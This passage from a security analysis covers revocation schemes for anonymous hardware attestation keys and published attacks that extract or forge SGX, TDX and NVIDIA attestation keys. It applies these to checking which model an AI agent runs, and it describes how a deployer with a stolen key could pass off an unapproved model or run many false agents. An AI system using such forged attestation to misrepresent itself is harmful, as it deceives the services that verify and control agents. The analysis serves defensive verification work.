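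Scaling those times by the number of exponentiations gives a rough estimate for longer lists. BLAC, a system for banning anonymous users, works on the same idea, and its proofs take 528 bytes plus 144 bytes for each entry (Rosenberg, 2024, *Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Programmable Anonymity, Moderation, and Reputation*).

| Entries on the list | Time to sign | Time to verify | Proof size, as in BLAC |
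|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 seconds | 0.16 seconds | 2 KB |
| 1,000 | 2.3 minutes | 14 seconds | 145 KB |
| 100,000 | 3.8 hours | 23 minutes | 14 MB |

These times are probably too high, because the 182 milliseconds include other work in the enclave and the exponentiations for list entries take less computation than some of those in the basic signature. But even a machine that performs 10,000 exponentiations a second would need 30 seconds to sign against 100,000 entries, and the service would need 20 seconds to check the result. Proving all the inequalities together saves a third of the signer's extra work and half of the verifier's, but the work still grows in proportion to the length of the list.

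Brickell and Li accepted this because they expected revocation to be rare. An attacker would have to physically break into each chip to steal its key. Their comparison with BLAC assumes a revocation list of ten entries. Henry and Goldberg (2013), in *Thinking Inside the BLAC Box*, found that the standard proofs require too much computation to be practical at a few hundred entries. Rosenberg reports that Intel's SGX also had significant efficiency problems because attestation time grew with the revocation list.

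SNARKBlock, which Rosenberg helped to develop, handles much longer lists. It divides the list into chunks, and the user makes and stores a separate proof for each one. When a new ban is added, the user redoes only the proof for the affected chunk. For each visit, the user combines the stored proofs into one short proof that services can't link to earlier ones. With 4 million entries, this proof is about 130 KB, compared with roughly 549 MB for BLAC. A server can check at least 35 proofs a second against a list of nearly 17 million entries.

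A new user must process the entire list before the first visit. *ShadowBlock* (2025) also criticises SNARKBlock because removing a single entry forces the remaining users to make new proofs. This matters for a website that lifts bans, but much less for stolen keys, which never become safe again. SNARKBlock's use of a hash function to compute tags is a bigger obstacle, because a TPM's DAA commands can't apply that function to the chip's secret. A confidential virtual machine could apply it to a secret of its own.

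Jeudy and Sanders propose a post-quantum version of EPID whose signatures would be about 170 KB with 10 signatures on the revocation list and 5.3 MB with 1,000. With 1,000 entries, the best earlier scheme, built from hash functions, produced 11.8 MB signatures and took nearly 90 seconds to sign. The new design has not been implemented, so its speed is unknown. Its signatures would grow by about 5 KB per entry, reaching roughly 500 MB with a list of 100,000.

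### Replacing the group's key

If an issuer can't tell which keys are stolen, it can create a new group public key and have every honest machine enrol again. Services then stop accepting the old key. Jeudy and Sanders compare this to rebooting the whole system, and consider it justified after a major breach but impractical for routine revocation.

The cryptography is easier than coordinating the change, since a TPM took less than a second to join in the vehicle prototype. The issuer has to reach every deployer, and services have to choose when to stop accepting the old key. Stopping early locks out honest agents that haven't enrolled again, but until services stop, the thief can keep using the stolen key. Anonymity is also weaker during the change for the last machines under the old key and the first under the new one.

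As a side effect, new keys let services empty their revocation lists, because every signature on those lists came from a credential that no longer works.

Re-keying stops a thief who copied only the DAA secret, because enrolling again requires the chip's endorsement key. It doesn't stop a deployer who extracted the secret from their own machine, because they can enrol the same genuine chip again and extract the new secret. To stop that deployer, the issuer needs to check for something that has changed since the theft. If a firmware update has fixed the flaw that allowed the extraction, the issuer can enrol only updated machines, but some flaws can't be fixed in firmware.

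Credentials that expire every few days amount to re-keying on a schedule. They limit how long a copied secret is useful and avoid a sudden emergency, but the issuer has to stay online. A deployer who can repeat the theft can also renew the credential.

### Keys that researchers have stolen

#### CacheQuote

*CacheQuote* (Dall, De Micheli et al., 2018) recovered part of an EPID private key from a Dell laptop with an Intel Skylake processor. The attack assumed control of the operating system, a threat SGX is supposed to withstand. This part was enough to recognise the laptop's signatures but not to forge new ones.

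Only the party that receives the signatures could exploit this, and at the time that was Intel. Dall and colleagues give the example of the messaging app Signal, which ran its contact-matching service in an enclave and used unlinkable signatures to hide its servers from the attestation provider. With the leaked part of a server's key, a malicious provider could link all of that server's attestations. The researchers notified Intel in January 2018, and the flaw was added to the public register of vulnerabilities.

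None of the defences above helps here, because they all look for false signatures. The deployer's best protection is to keep the signing software up to date.

#### Outdated machines that still passed

*How Stuff Gets eXposed*, a survey of attacks on SGX, describes a more serious theft. The researchers used an already public flaw to extract complete attestation keys from an outdated PC. They could then sign their own reports and run enclave software outside SGX.

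The researchers used a stolen attestation key to imitate a real enclave to PowerDVD, a program that plays protected Blu-ray discs. Its key server couldn't detect the imitation, so it gave them the keys for decrypting discs. CyberLink, which makes PowerDVD, accepted outdated machines because it couldn't expect customers to install firmware updates just to watch a film. The researchers expected CyberLink to keep accepting them.

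The researchers also bought an inexpensive PC and registered it with Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps transactions private by storing one master key in every participant's enclave. The PC passed attestation despite a known flaw, and they extracted the master key from it. That key could decrypt every private transaction since the chain began, although it wasn't an attestation key.

Intel had known about the flaw since December 2021, and it became public in August 2022. Intel planned to have its attestation service accept unpatched machines until March 2023, to give manufacturers time to distribute updates, but later brought the deadline forward to 29 November 2022. Across six major SGX flaws, manufacturers took almost two months on average to release updates.

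Secret Network reacted faster, stopping all new registrations within days of hearing from the researchers in October. It readmitted processor types without the flaw in November. It couldn't restore the secrecy of old transactions, because anyone who had already extracted the key could still use it.

An agent service should set its own minimum firmware level rather than accept every version the vendor still allows. A strict minimum will exclude some honest deployers who are waiting for an update. The service should also decide in advance how it would suspend attestation, since it may have only days to react.

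#### The physical attacks of 2025

Keeping a machine up to date is no longer enough to protect its attestation keys either. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted the provisioning certification key from Intel servers that Intel's attestation rated as fully up to date. That key certifies the keys that sign quotes, so they could forge any SGX or TDX report. The attack requires physical access to the machine and less than $1,000 of equipment, much of it second-hand. Earlier work had put the cost of a comparable setup at about $170,000.

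The attack undermines NVIDIA's attestation too. A service relies on the processor's report to show that the GPU's evidence comes from the same machine. With a forged report, Chuang and colleagues could present evidence from a GPU in a different computer as if it came from their own machine. They passed NVIDIA's attestation while running a language-model application without any protection. A dishonest deployer could use the same method to claim that an agent runs an approved model when it runs another.

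They also showed that the operator of a server in BuilderNet, a system that assembles Ethereum blocks, could extract the server's secrets and profit from other people's trades without being detected.

On AMD's newest server processors, researchers took a signing key from software inside a confidential virtual machine, but not AMD's attestation key. This is still a risk for an anonymous agent, because a DAA secret and the private key for the agent's connection might be just as exposed in a virtual machine's memory.

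TEE.fail works on machines with DDR5 memory, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. WireTap and Battering RAM, two similar attacks disclosed shortly before it, worked only on machines with the older DDR4.

Intel and AMD both published advisories, but said their products aren't meant to prevent attacks that require physical access. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that this is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to protect against. The objection is fair, because vendors sell the technology to customers who don't want to trust the machine's operator. But a verifier has to base its trust on what the hardware can withstand, and the vendors have made clear that it can't withstand an operator with the right equipment.

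Intel considers it impossible to change the memory encryption of current processors with an update, according to Chuang and colleagues (2026), who expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Some blockchain projects have responded by checking that a machine is in a secure data centre, or by accepting only particular processors known to be in one.

### Who holds the machine

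If the deployer keeps the server at home or in its own office, a valid TDX quote shows only that the deployer is honest or hasn't bothered to extract a key. At $1,000 for the extraction equipment, a deployer who runs 10,000 false agents with one stolen key pays ten cents for each. If a service's basename limits the key to 20 agents, the cost rises to $50 each, though the deployer can reuse the equipment on the next server and the key at other services.

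Such a quote may be good enough to limit spam or give an agent a small discount, but not for a payment system or a hospital database, where one false agent could be worth far more than $1,000. Such a service should treat the model claim as an unverified statement by the deployer and restrict what the agent can do accordingly.

None of these attacks extracted a DAA key from a TPM, but few people are known to use DAA on TPMs, so attackers have had little reason to try. A verifier therefore shouldn't conclude that TPMs are safer.

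A machine in a third party's data centre deserves more confidence, because the deployer would need help from the provider's staff to steal a key physically. Software flaws remain a risk, and the provider could attack its own machines. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* notes that a cloud customer couldn't have carried out the attack on Secret Network, but that the provider's administrators plausibly could have. So the service still has to require current firmware and decide whether it trusts the provider, but it doesn't have to trust the deployer with the hardware.

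This applies only if the service knows the machine is in the data centre, which requires evidence from the provider, such as a list of its processors. An agent using a key stolen from a home server couldn't prove that its processor is on that list. An issuer could instead enrol only machines in approved data centres and give them credentials that expire quickly, so that a server can't keep attesting for agents after the provider sells it. Without either check, the service should assume that the deployer holds the machine.
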